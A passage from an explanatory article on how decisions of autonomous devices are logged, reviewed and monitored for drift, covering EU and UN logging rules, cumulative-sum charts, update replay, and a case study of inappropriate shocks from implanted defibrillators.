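He also suggests keeping full records of all decisions for 24 hours, then keeping full records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This would make it hard to find unsound decisions that no monitor flagged. Keeping full records of a random 1% of all decisions would help, and add only about 17 to 42 MB per robot per day.

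### Who should examine the record

| Reviewer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The device itself | Has all its internal data and can react at once | Tends to repeat its own mistakes |
| A second device | Can react at once and may use different sensors and software | May share the same errors and knows less about the reasons |
| The maker | Knows the software and can compare thousands of devices | Finding a fault may cost it money |
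| An independent auditor | Has less to lose from a critical verdict | Is slower and depends on others for data and expertise |

A device that reviews its own decisions can detect that a command had no effect, but it evaluates its choices using the same beliefs that led to them. A car that misreads a school bus's flashing lights as off will also approve its decision to drive on. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but note that this would break their rule that data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, which keeps the recorder from influencing the robot.

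A second device helps most when it differs from the one it checks. In the smart-city example, four other cars of the same make were near the accident and shared information about hazards, but none detected the pedestrian, presumably because they used similar software. A camera on a lamp post, running another company's software, would have been a better check.

The maker is often the first to notice a problem. Waymo found the school bus problem through its own monitoring, and only Waymo could trace it to a particular software release. But a maker's favourable review of its own product deserves less trust than a critical one. Waymo supplied the favourable estimate about the Santa Monica collision, for example, and outsiders could not easily check it.

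Semião and colleagues, who proposed Design for Accountability, preferred an independent outsider for periodic audits. If the maker selects the cases, even an outside auditor will see only what the maker wants to show. The auditor should therefore draw its own sample from a numbered list of all decisions, receive the original records, and be able to have the software rerun with different inputs. The auditor also needs an expert on the device, as the exoskeleton investigators discovered.

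These reviewers can also check one another. A second device can flag doubtful decisions immediately, the maker can investigate them, and an auditor can re-examine a random sample of the maker's verdicts. If the auditor checks 100 decisions that the maker called sound and agrees with every verdict, probably less than about 3% of the maker's "sound" verdicts are wrong.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products. Most household gadgets are not high-risk, and cars come mainly under separate rules.

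These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, so it is more relevant to smart objects.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's input. Each car must have a data store that records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where appropriate, a reason such as a system failure. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The reason is only a category, so an entry can show that a car began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:03:22 but not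 why it braked instead of swerving. The United States does not apply this regulation, so it does not cover Waymo's cars there.

The legal requirements therefore concern events much more than reasons:

| Record | Events | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box (2022 draft) | Readings, movements and commands | Optional text, without alternatives |
| ProvThings | Commands and what triggered them | The app or rule responsible |
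| TRACE | Readings, actions and deviations from the plan | The alternatives and the device's stated reason |
| EU AI Act logs | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not required |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Switching on and off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | A category of cause |

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so devices already in use stay under the older rules. Under Article 9, people who claim compensation must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise.

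A company that never kept records has nothing to disclose, which could reward poor logging. The Directive partly prevents this, because courts must also presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Under its recitals, such breaches include the absence of legally required logging. The law probably doesn't require a household water valve to log its decisions, so a neighbour with a ruined ceiling would need a different provision. That provision lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour can show that a defect is likely.

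## Judging decisions as the device and its surroundings change

A decision record describes a device at one moment, but many devices stay in use for years. In that time, the device, its inputs or its surroundings may change enough to make earlier evidence about its decisions less valid. Engineers call this "drift", and it can make sound decisions unsound in at least four ways.

| What changes | Example | What a self-test can notice |
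|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A ventilation system's carbon dioxide sensor gradually starts to read too low, so the fan comes on too late | A dead sensor, but a gradual error only if the test includes a known reference |
| Software | After an update, Waymo's cars drive on past stopped school buses | A damaged or incomplete installation |
| Inputs or users | An app that finds its position in a mine runs on a new phone, carried by a new person | Usually nothing |
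| Goals or norms | Someone in a home with an automatic water valve starts a treatment that needs running water | Nothing |

According to *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of machine learning on very small devices, sensors drift because of ageing, temperature changes and mechanical stress. Software can correct the readings, but the correction also goes out of date. *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) compared readings from low-cost carbon dioxide sensors at Cape Point, South Africa, with accurate measurements from March to October 2023. The correction models did worse than in an earlier test, although the corrected readings were still much better than the raw ones. The sensors kept producing readings, so they would presumably have passed a self-test that checked only for a response.

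A software update can improve decisions in one situation and worsen them in others. In *Nazar*, Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) adjusted a network that identifies animals in photographs to work better in fog. It then identified 66.7% of the foggy images correctly but only 26.8% of the clear ones. A version adjusted to clear images got 74.6% of those right.

The mine example comes from *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026). Their models recognise places in an old German silver mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers returned after 34 months with a newer phone and a person whose recordings they had not used for training. They tested 299 trained copies of the model, and 95% had a precision of at least 0.39. That is 16.5 times chance, but a model with that precision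 could still give more wrong answers than right ones. Some of the errors arose because the original markers were gone and the researchers could not put new ones in exactly the same places.

Researchers usually test such models on a random part of the data from a single recording campaign, so the test involves the same phones and people as the training. Platte and colleagues found that this method overstated performance by 0.14 when the phone changed and by 0.41 when the person changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

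Goals can change while the device and its data stay the same. Suppose the household water valve closes when it estimates a 10% probability of a leak. A missed leak costs 2,000 euros and a needless closure costs 40. Then someone in the home starts dialysis, which needs a steady water supply, and the cost of a needless closure rises to 1,000 euros. Closing now costs 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 euros on average, while staying open costs 0.10 × 2,000 = 200. The valve should therefore stay open, but it will keep closing until someone changes its settings.

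### Detecting a slow rise in unsound decisions

Drift can raise the number of unsound decisions so slowly that no single week looks unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up the small excesses in the same way as the running total that detected tampering with KnowSafe's glucose sensors:

S = max(0, previous S + count − k)

The count is the number of unsound decisions reviewers confirmed that week, and k is an allowance slightly above the usual number. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long good period does not delay the alarm when decisions get worse. With k = 3 and an alarm above 5, weekly counts of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 give totals of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in week five. A steady count of 4 would set off the alarm in week six.

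Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, give common settings of the normal average plus half a standard deviation for the allowance, k, and four standard deviations for the alarm threshold. If unsound decisions occur independently and average two a week, the standard deviation is about 1.4, so k is about 2.7 and the threshold is about 5.7, close to the values in the example.

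A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The table shows average times for k = 3, assuming unsound decisions occur independently and the total starts at zero.

| Alarm when S is above | Time to a false alarm, at 2 a week | Time to an alarm after a rise to 4 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 8 years | 6 weeks |
| 8 | 80 years | 9 weeks |

Smaller rises take much longer to detect. With the middle threshold, detecting a rise from two to three a week takes about 19 weeks on average.

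Reported delays can make a strict threshold look better than it is. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three thresholds in 48 runs with artificial drift in clinical risk models and notes that the average delay includes only the drifts that the chart detected. If a chart catches six of ten drifts after five weeks each and misses the other four, its average delay is still five weeks. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. The choice depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much work a false alarm would cause.

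The chart also depends on correct settings. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that incorrect settings can cause false alerts and long delays. They developed a more flexible chart and tried it on Dutch records of joint replacements.

### Getting enough verdicts

Someone has to review decisions to get the counts for the chart. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article about software that would clear healthy patients without a radiologist. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal.

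Random sampling is unbiased, but it detects changes slowly when unsound decisions are rare. Suppose a fleet of devices makes 10,000 decisions a week, 10 of them unsound, and reviewers check 200 at random. They will find about one unsound decision every five weeks. If the true number doubles, they will need about 40 weeks to be reasonably sure that it has risen.

If there are 10 unsound decisions a week and the monitor catches 90% of them, reviewers would find nine, or 18 if the number of unsound decisions doubled. However, the drift may also affect the monitor. If a worn camera doubles the number of unsound decisions to 20 and makes the monitor miss 11 of them, reviewers still find nine a week and the chart stays flat.

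It would help to review a random sample of 200 unflagged decisions each week. Reviewers would have found an unsound decision about once a year before the camera wore out, and would find one every four or five weeks afterwards. They should review the same number each week, because extra reviews would turn up more unsound decisions even if the device had not changed.

A monitor that keeps learning can gradually stop flagging failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a failure detector for robots that adjusts its own alarm threshold. In one set of simulated tasks, the detector flagged only 29.4% of failures when it adjusted the threshold after every attempt. When it adjusted the threshold only after successful attempts, it flagged 94.1% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.2% of successes. False alarms rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift combined. Adjusting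 only after successes also requires a person or another system to confirm which attempts succeeded.

Some methods don't need verdicts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that measures how much sampled versions of a model disagree about new inputs. The method needs little computing power, so it suits small devices. Other methods check whether recent inputs differ statistically from older ones.

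Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five methods for detecting changes in input data, using a standard dataset about people's incomes and simulated 30-day periods. When there was no drift, an index popular in industry raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day. Another method hardly ever raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the real drift. Singh states that a stricter statistical threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed tables list the same number with and without it. Many household devices make far fewer than 200 decisions a day, so their makers would have to combine data from many days or many homes.

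### What pooling hides

Combining data from a whole fleet gives a maker enough decisions to detect a small general rise in unsound ones, but it can also hide a serious problem in one home. Suppose 1,000 homes average one unsound decision a year each, and the rate in one home rises to 20. The expected total increases by only 19, from 1,000 to 1,019, which is less than the 32 or so by which it would typically vary by chance.

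A separate chart for each home would reveal the problem but create others. With 10,000 homes and the middle threshold in the table above, about 24 homes would have a false alarm each week. Raising the threshold to 8 would reduce this to two or three, but detection would take three weeks longer. Most homes would also have too few decisions for the chart to work.

Makers can instead chart performance separately for groups of devices that probably share the same problems, such as those with the same sensor or software version. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) did this for groups of patients, using simulated shifts, because a model can get worse for one group while its overall performance appears stable.

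Even similar devices may need separate corrections. In *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) put pairs of cheap and more expensive sensors at five spots in one university laboratory for six months. On average, the cheap carbon monoxide sensor read 3.7 parts per million higher than the more expensive one near the entrance, and 1.8 higher near a window. Subtracting the average gap for all five spots, about 2.6, from every cheap sensor's readings would leave an error of about one part per million at both the entrance and the window.

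Hao and colleagues' system, Nazar, is designed to find the right groups automatically. Each phone or other mobile device flags an input when its model's confidence falls below 90%, and sends the result for every input to a central log with details such as the time, place and weather. In one small example, both entries from snowy weather are flagged, compared with one of the three from clear days. New York also stands out, with two of its three entries flagged, but one of those two was in the snow. Once Nazar sets the snowy entries aside, New York no longer stands out, so Nazar adjusts the model only for snow.

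Hao and colleagues tested Nazar on 27,604 images from cars in European cities, using about 80% of them as new inputs. They spread the images over dates from January to April 2020 and added artificial rain, snow or fog to match historical weather. Nazar's average accuracy was 10–19% higher than that of a model that adapted to all the new images together. Finding a cause and producing the adjusted models took about 50 minutes. But in a separate test where a few animal species dominated each location, Nazar did not always beat this simpler approach.

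The researchers simulated both the devices and the weather, so these results do not show how well Nazar would work on phones in daily use. Nazar adjusts a model by making it more confident, and then uses that confidence to look for further drift. Accuracy rose in the tests, but an operator without correct answers to check against could not tell whether a model had become more accurate or only more confident.

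### A test in two hospital groups

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use by installing a monitoring platform at two British hospital groups and running two commercial products on past chest X-rays. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

The researchers used cumulative-sum charts that adjusted for each patient's age and sex, so that a run of older patients would not look like drift. They used the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the software would report a given abnormality. The software's output was stable for most abnormalities, but these results cover only one site, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the team collected the other site's data too late.

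Luis and colleagues also checked how often people agreed with the software. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one site but rose at the other. The researchers suspected growing automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

If reviewers start accepting more of a device's decisions, they will confirm fewer unsound ones, and the monitoring chart could show an improvement that had not happened. Including some cases with known answers would show whether the reviewers' judgments had changed.

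### What regulators ask makers to measure

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specific changes in advance. The agency published its first final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thought the plans could be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

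For example, the maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain its software every year. The plan could require a test on records from 500 new patients and allow a release only if the software missed no more than 2% of dangerous blood sugar lows in any age group. This test would measure decisions only on stored cases before release, so it would not detect a sensor that wore out afterwards.

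In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comments on ways to evaluate how AI-enabled devices perform in the real world. Zamzmi and colleagues, several of whom work at the agency, had already tried cumulative-sum charts on medical images. In one simulation, the charts detected a shift from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. They measured changes in the images, not whether the software's conclusions were right. The reports that manufacturers must send the FDA cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

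Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a post-market monitoring plan. They must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. This could include reviewing samples of decisions, but the Act largely leaves the choice of measures to the provider. Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents.

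UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, ties measurement more closely to particular claims. Developers write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and attach safety performance indicators with thresholds to its claims. For example, a carmaker might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters, and track how often they do. If the rate goes above the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has complained or been hurt.

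| Requirement or method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plan | Decisions on test cases, before an update |
| FDA incident reports | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance, which may include decisions |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents |
| UL 4600 indicators | Whatever the claim concerns, including decisions or component failures |

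### When an update makes earlier evidence void

A safety case can become outdated without anyone noticing. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, point out that evidence is valid only in the context where engineers obtained it or to which it applies. They link the failure rates assumed for important components to the parts of the safety case that rely on them. If a component fails more often than its limit allows, engineers know which parts of the case to revisit.

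In the example of a driverless factory vehicle, the control system's limit is 3.41 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures an hour. At that rate, 100,000 vehicles running nonstop would have one failure about every 335 years. A single failure would therefore cast serious doubt on the assumption that the system meets the limit, but years without one would do little to confirm it. The method covers component failures, but engineers could link claims about decisions to field data in the same way.

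The law partly addresses updates. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which generally means an unplanned change that affects its compliance or a change to its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is similar to the FDA's approach. But approving a change in advance does not show that evidence about the old version applies to the new one.

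Engineers can find out how much of it does by replaying stored decisions. Suppose the old software handled 3,000 school bus encounters without an error, so that an error rate much above 1 in 1,000 is unlikely. If the new software makes the same choice in all 3,000, the two versions probably differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ:

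New error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of differing choices

Its error rate is therefore probably below 2 in 1,000. Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If 40 choices differ, reviewers need to examine only those 40 to see whether the update introduced errors in the stored cases.

The replay has to cover situations that the update was not meant to affect, because side effects like those of Waymo's August 2025 release could otherwise go unnoticed. Replay is also less reliable when one decision affects the next. If the new software would have approached the bus more slowly, the stored camera images don't show what the car would have seen.

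Evidence that a model decides soundly may no longer apply after the model is retrained, even with the same method and data. Platte and colleagues trained one type of model repeatedly with identical settings. Its average performance was clearly good enough to pass a test, but the worst 5% of the copies scored less than a tenth of the chance level. A maker therefore has to test the copy it will release. If every device keeps learning in its owner's home, each one eventually needs its own evidence.

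Replay cannot detect a worn sensor, because the stored readings come from before the wear, so engineers have to compare the sensor with a reference. New users require new cases, as the mine study showed. When a goal changes, the records of old readings and choices remain accurate, but reviewers have to judge the choices again before using them as evidence about the future. In the home with the dialysis patient, closing the valve at a 10% leak probability was sound last year but would be a mistake today.

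## Implanted defibrillators: shocks judged one by one

For decades, cardiologists have judged the decisions of the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) separately from the condition of its parts. An ICD is a battery-powered unit under the skin, with one or more wires, called leads, that usually run into the heart. Its main job is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes. It also treats ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in the same chambers that ranges from harmless to deadly. A shock can end either rhythm, but it is painful, and ICDs sometimes shock patients who have neither.

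### From heartbeat to shock

An ICD senses each heartbeat as an electrical signal and measures the interval to the next. An interval of 320 milliseconds means a heart rate of about 188 beats a minute (60,000 divided by 320). A doctor sets the rate at which the device should act and how long the fast rhythm must last. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the ICDs in SCD-HeFT, a large heart failure trial, acted when at least 18 of 24 beats came at 188 a minute or faster.

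Heart rate alone does not show where a rhythm starts. Exercise speeds up the heart, and so can atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes the further tests that ICDs use.

| Test | What suggests a ventricular rhythm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumps suddenly instead of climbing | Some ventricular tachycardia starts during exercise |
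| Stability | The beats are evenly spaced | Atrial fibrillation looks more regular at high rates |
| Shape | The signal differs from a stored normal beat | The result depends on how close a match the doctor requires |
| Comparison with the atria | The ventricles beat faster than the atria | The device needs a lead in the atrium |

One manufacturer's shape test withholds treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match the stored beat by 70% or more. Lowering the 70% threshold would prevent more needless shocks but make the device miss more true ventricular tachycardia. In the fastest rate zone, some ICDs skip several of these tests and treat at once.

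Treatment often begins with antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak electrical pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, which can interrupt a tachycardia without a shock. If pacing fails, the device delivers a shock.

### A normal check after two wrong treatments

A routine check covers the battery, the leads and the sensing of heartbeats. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Simpson, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) lists signs of a failing lead, such as electrical resistance that rises by more than half within a week. But a device can pass such a check just after treating a patient wrongly, as *Multiple inappropriate implantable cardiac defibrillator therapies in rapid succession* (Marbach, Yeo and colleagues, 2017) shows.

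A 74-year-old man went to hospital because his ICD was beeping. Several hours earlier he had felt a jolt and seen a spark while plugging in his phone. The device and lead readings were normal, but the ICD had stored electrograms, which are recordings of the electrical signals it sensed. The first showed a steady heartbeat of about 71 a minute, with extra signals 210 milliseconds apart on top of it. The ICD had counted these as a heart rate of about 286 a minute and delivered a burst of eight pacing pulses. In the second recording the extra signals were faster, and the ICD had delivered a 35-joule shock.

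Marbach and colleagues found the cause by elimination. The signals were too fast for a ventricular rhythm. A broken lead was unlikely to show up for the first time in both recording channels at once, and a loose connection was unlikely to appear years after the operation. Either fault would also have raised the electrical resistance. That left outside interference, so they questioned the patient further and learned that he had used a nerve-stimulation machine on his feet a few minutes before plugging in the phone. The second set of signals matched the 60-hertz frequency of North American mains electricity, which pointed to a faulty socket.

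The beeping came from a damaged-lead alert, which had counted eight bursts of implausibly fast signals. The leads were fine, but the alert got the patient to a doctor.

It is less clear whether the decision to shock was unsound. If a signal looks like ventricular fibrillation, shocking is reasonable, because waiting could kill the patient. But the reviewers relied partly on features the ICD itself had recorded, such as the speed of the signals, so better software might have recognised the interference.

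### What counts as an appropriate shock

Reviewers label each shock appropriate or inappropriate, but their definitions differ. *Appropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy in Patients with Ventricular Arrhythmia of Unclear Cause* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) counts a treatment as appropriate if the defibrillator gave it for ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* (Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues, 2025) also requires the rhythm to meet the criteria programmed into the device.

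Suppose an ICD should act at 188 beats a minute or above, and a patient has ventricular tachycardia at 150. The device counts every beat twice, so it reads a rate of 300 and gives a shock. The shock is appropriate under the first definition because the rhythm was ventricular, but inappropriate under the second because the true rate was below the limit. The second definition works only if reviewers apply its criteria to the true rhythm. An ICD shocks when its own readings meet the criteria, so judging by those readings would make almost every shock appropriate.

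One episode can also contain a good decision and a bad one. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* (Jimenez-Lopez, Arias and colleagues, 2012) describes a 73-year-old man with true ventricular tachycardia at 240 beats a minute. His ICD gave a burst of pacing while it charged for a shock, and the pacing restored a normal rhythm. The device then checked the next few beats, and would have cancelled the shock if four out of five intervals between them had been longer than 410 milliseconds. But it counted the T wave, the signal of the heart muscle recovering after a beat, as another beat. This made two intervals look short, so the device shocked a heart that was already beating normally. Its sensing and pacing readings were also normal.

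### How often ICDs get it wrong

In *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II*, a central group of reviewers judged every stored shock episode from a trial in people who had survived a heart attack. They found 184 of 590 episodes, or 31%, inappropriate. Watanabe, Okajima and colleagues (2017) collected cases from 50 Japanese hospitals between 1997 and 2014 for *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks*. Two other studies, EFFORTLESS and PRAETORIAN, included defibrillators whose lead lies under the skin instead of inside the heart.

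| Study | Design | Follow-up | Patients with an inappropriate shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT II | 719 ICD patients in a randomised trial | About 20 months on average | 11.5% |
| SCD-HeFT | 811 ICD patients in a randomised trial | Median 45.5 months | 17.4% |
| EFFORTLESS | Registry of ICDs with a lead under the skin | One year; five years | 8.7%; 16.9% |
| PRAETORIAN | 849 patients randomised between two types of ICD | Median of about four years | 9.6% (lead under the skin); 6.9% (lead in the heart) |
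| Japanese series | 4,089 patients, retrospective | Median 3.9 years for affected patients | 10.2%, including needless pacing |
| Noordman and colleagues | 257 patients, retrospective | Median 6.2 years | 6.6% |

The EFFORTLESS figures come from a paper by Simpson and colleagues. The same paper gives PRAETORIAN figures of about 10% at one year and 15% at five years for both types of ICD, but the table uses the trial's main report from 2020, which lists 41 of 426 patients and 29 of 423. The studies differ too much in patients, settings and length to be used to rank the devices.

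Most of these were errors of judgement. In MADIT II, atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from above the ventricles triggered 80% of the inappropriate shocks, and abnormal sensing triggered the rest. In the Japanese series, the same kinds of rhythm accounted for 89% of the needless treatments. In those cases the ICD usually detected the fast heartbeat correctly but misidentified where the rhythm came from, an error that a check of the battery and leads cannot detect.

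Judging each treatment separately can also obscure how one led to another. Watanabe and colleagues describe a 61-year-old man whose ICD counted T waves as beats during a harmless rhythm and gave a burst of pacing. The pacing set off a dangerous tachycardia, and a second burst turned that into ventricular fibrillation, which the ICD ended with a shock. The shock was appropriate on its own, but the man needed it only because of the device's earlier mistake. Needless treatment set off a ventricular arrhythmia in 17 of the 772 episodes in the series.

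### Whether reviewers agree

In *Prospective Observational Study of Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Primary Prevention*, two electrophysiologists (heart rhythm specialists) classify each recording independently. They see no other clinical information, which should reduce outcome bias. If they disagree about the initial rhythm, a third specialist decides.

The largest test of agreement is *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Electrogram Adjudication for Device Registries* (2011). Seven electrophysiologists classified 5,279 shock episodes from a random sample of 2,000 American patients and judged the shocks appropriate in 70% of them. A defibrillator shocks only when it classifies a rhythm as needing treatment, so the reviewers agreed with the device's decision to shock roughly 70% of the time.

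The researchers measured agreement between reviewers with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' kappa was 0.84 for ICDs with a lead in the atrium and 0.61 for those without. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two reviewers each called 70% of shocks appropriate at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). On that assumption, the two kappas would correspond to agreement on about 93% and 84% of cases. For ICDs without an atrial lead, even the same reviewer's verdicts on two readings of the same recordings had a kappa of only 0.69. A more complete record therefore made verdicts more consistent, even though the reviewers had the same expertise.

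Local doctors' verdicts also agreed fairly well with a central panel's, with a kappa of 0.79 in Gaber and Greenlee's *The Reliability of Clinical Adjudication Panels in the Longitudinal Study*. This is some reassurance about the Japanese series, in which the hospitals judged their own patients' treatments. Kappa for appropriateness was 0.72 within the central panel and 0.60 within an external panel. Agreement between the two panels' final answers varied widely by question, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.95. The lowest is little better than chance, although Gaber and Greenlee call the panels reliable.

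### Does a needless shock shorten life?

Patients who had an inappropriate shock in MADIT II later died at 2.29 times the rate of other patients. In SCD-HeFT, Poole and colleagues found corresponding ratios of 1.98 for inappropriate shocks and 5.68 for appropriate ones. The shocks might damage the heart, or they might be more common in patients whose hearts are already failing.

Poole and colleagues adjusted the SCD-HeFT figures for age and illness, and counted each patient as unshocked until the first shock. The raw figures seem to link inappropriate shocks to fewer deaths. Of the 87 patients who had only inappropriate shocks, 11.5% died, compared with 15.9% of the 542 who had no recorded shock. But those 87 patients were younger, with a median age of 54 instead of 61, and patients have to live long enough to get a shock.

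Even an adjusted figure cannot separate the effect of the shock from that of the rhythm that triggered it. Atrial fibrillation often accompanies serious heart disease, so it could explain both the shocks and the deaths. Shocks from lead failure allow a better comparison, because a broken wire is less closely related to the state of the heart. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study that followed 1,411 ICD patients for a median of three years. Multiple shocks from atrial fibrillation were associated with a death rate 1.4 times as high, whereas shocks from lead failure had no effect on mortality.

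In *Survival after shock therapy in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator and cardiac resynchronization therapy-defibrillator recipients* (2013), Powell, Saxon and colleagues addressed the same question with data from remotely monitored patients. Powell's group concluded that the extra deaths came from the underlying condition, according to *ALTITUDE Study* (2011), Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's report on his presentation of the results.

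The evidence therefore favours illness as the main explanation, but it does not show that needless treatment is harmless. The Japanese patient's ICD directly caused his ventricular fibrillation, and such events may be too rare to show up in a comparison of death rates.

### From verdicts to a tested change of policy

According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors once set ICDs to respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates because they believed any delay could be fatal. Electrogram reviews showed that these settings led to needless shocks. If many of those shocks came from atrial rhythms or from arrhythmias that would soon stop, an ICD that waited longer or ignored slower rhythms should give fewer of them.

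But the reviews could not show that waiting was safe. When an ICD had treated a ventricular tachycardia, reviewers could confirm the rhythm but not whether it would have ended by itself. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that in PREPARE, an early study of the new settings, 9% of patients had a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of an earlier group.

The MADIT-RIT trial, led by the cardiologist Arthur Moss, then tested the policy by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings. None of the patients had yet had a life-threatening arrhythmia.

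| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | Do not treat | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group, and 76% lower in the delayed group. Deaths were 55% lower in the high-rate group and 44% lower in the delayed group, though the difference for the delayed group could have been due to chance. BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) reports that the groups did not differ in how often patients fainted. Doctors would expect more fainting if the new settings were leaving dangerous rhythms untreated.

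The number of appropriate treatments fell too. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) took this as a sign that many slower ventricular tachycardias stop without treatment. So an ICD treatment can be labeled "appropriate" because the rhythm was truly ventricular and still be unnecessary, and the electrogram reviews had no category for such cases.

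The 55% fall in deaths is surprisingly large. If a fifth of patients with conventional settings get a needless treatment, and the treatment itself doubles their risk of death, preventing all of these treatments would reduce deaths by only about 17%. The trial's margin of error for the high-rate group ran from 15% to 76%, so the true effect may be much smaller. Unneeded treatment of true ventricular rhythms may also do harm. The American College of Cardiology raised this possibility for pacing and called the results "hypothesis generating".

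Stuart's news report on the trial, *AHA*, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who accepted that the new policy of waiting would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected better survival overall. Stuart also notes that Boston Scientific, an ICD manufacturer, funded the trial. Later evidence supports the policy. Fleeman and Aleong report that in another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, waiting for 30 of 40 fast beats instead of 18 of 24 reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. In a registry described in *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, doctors set more than 500 ICDs to act only above 220 beats a minute, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting.

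### Getting better settings into use

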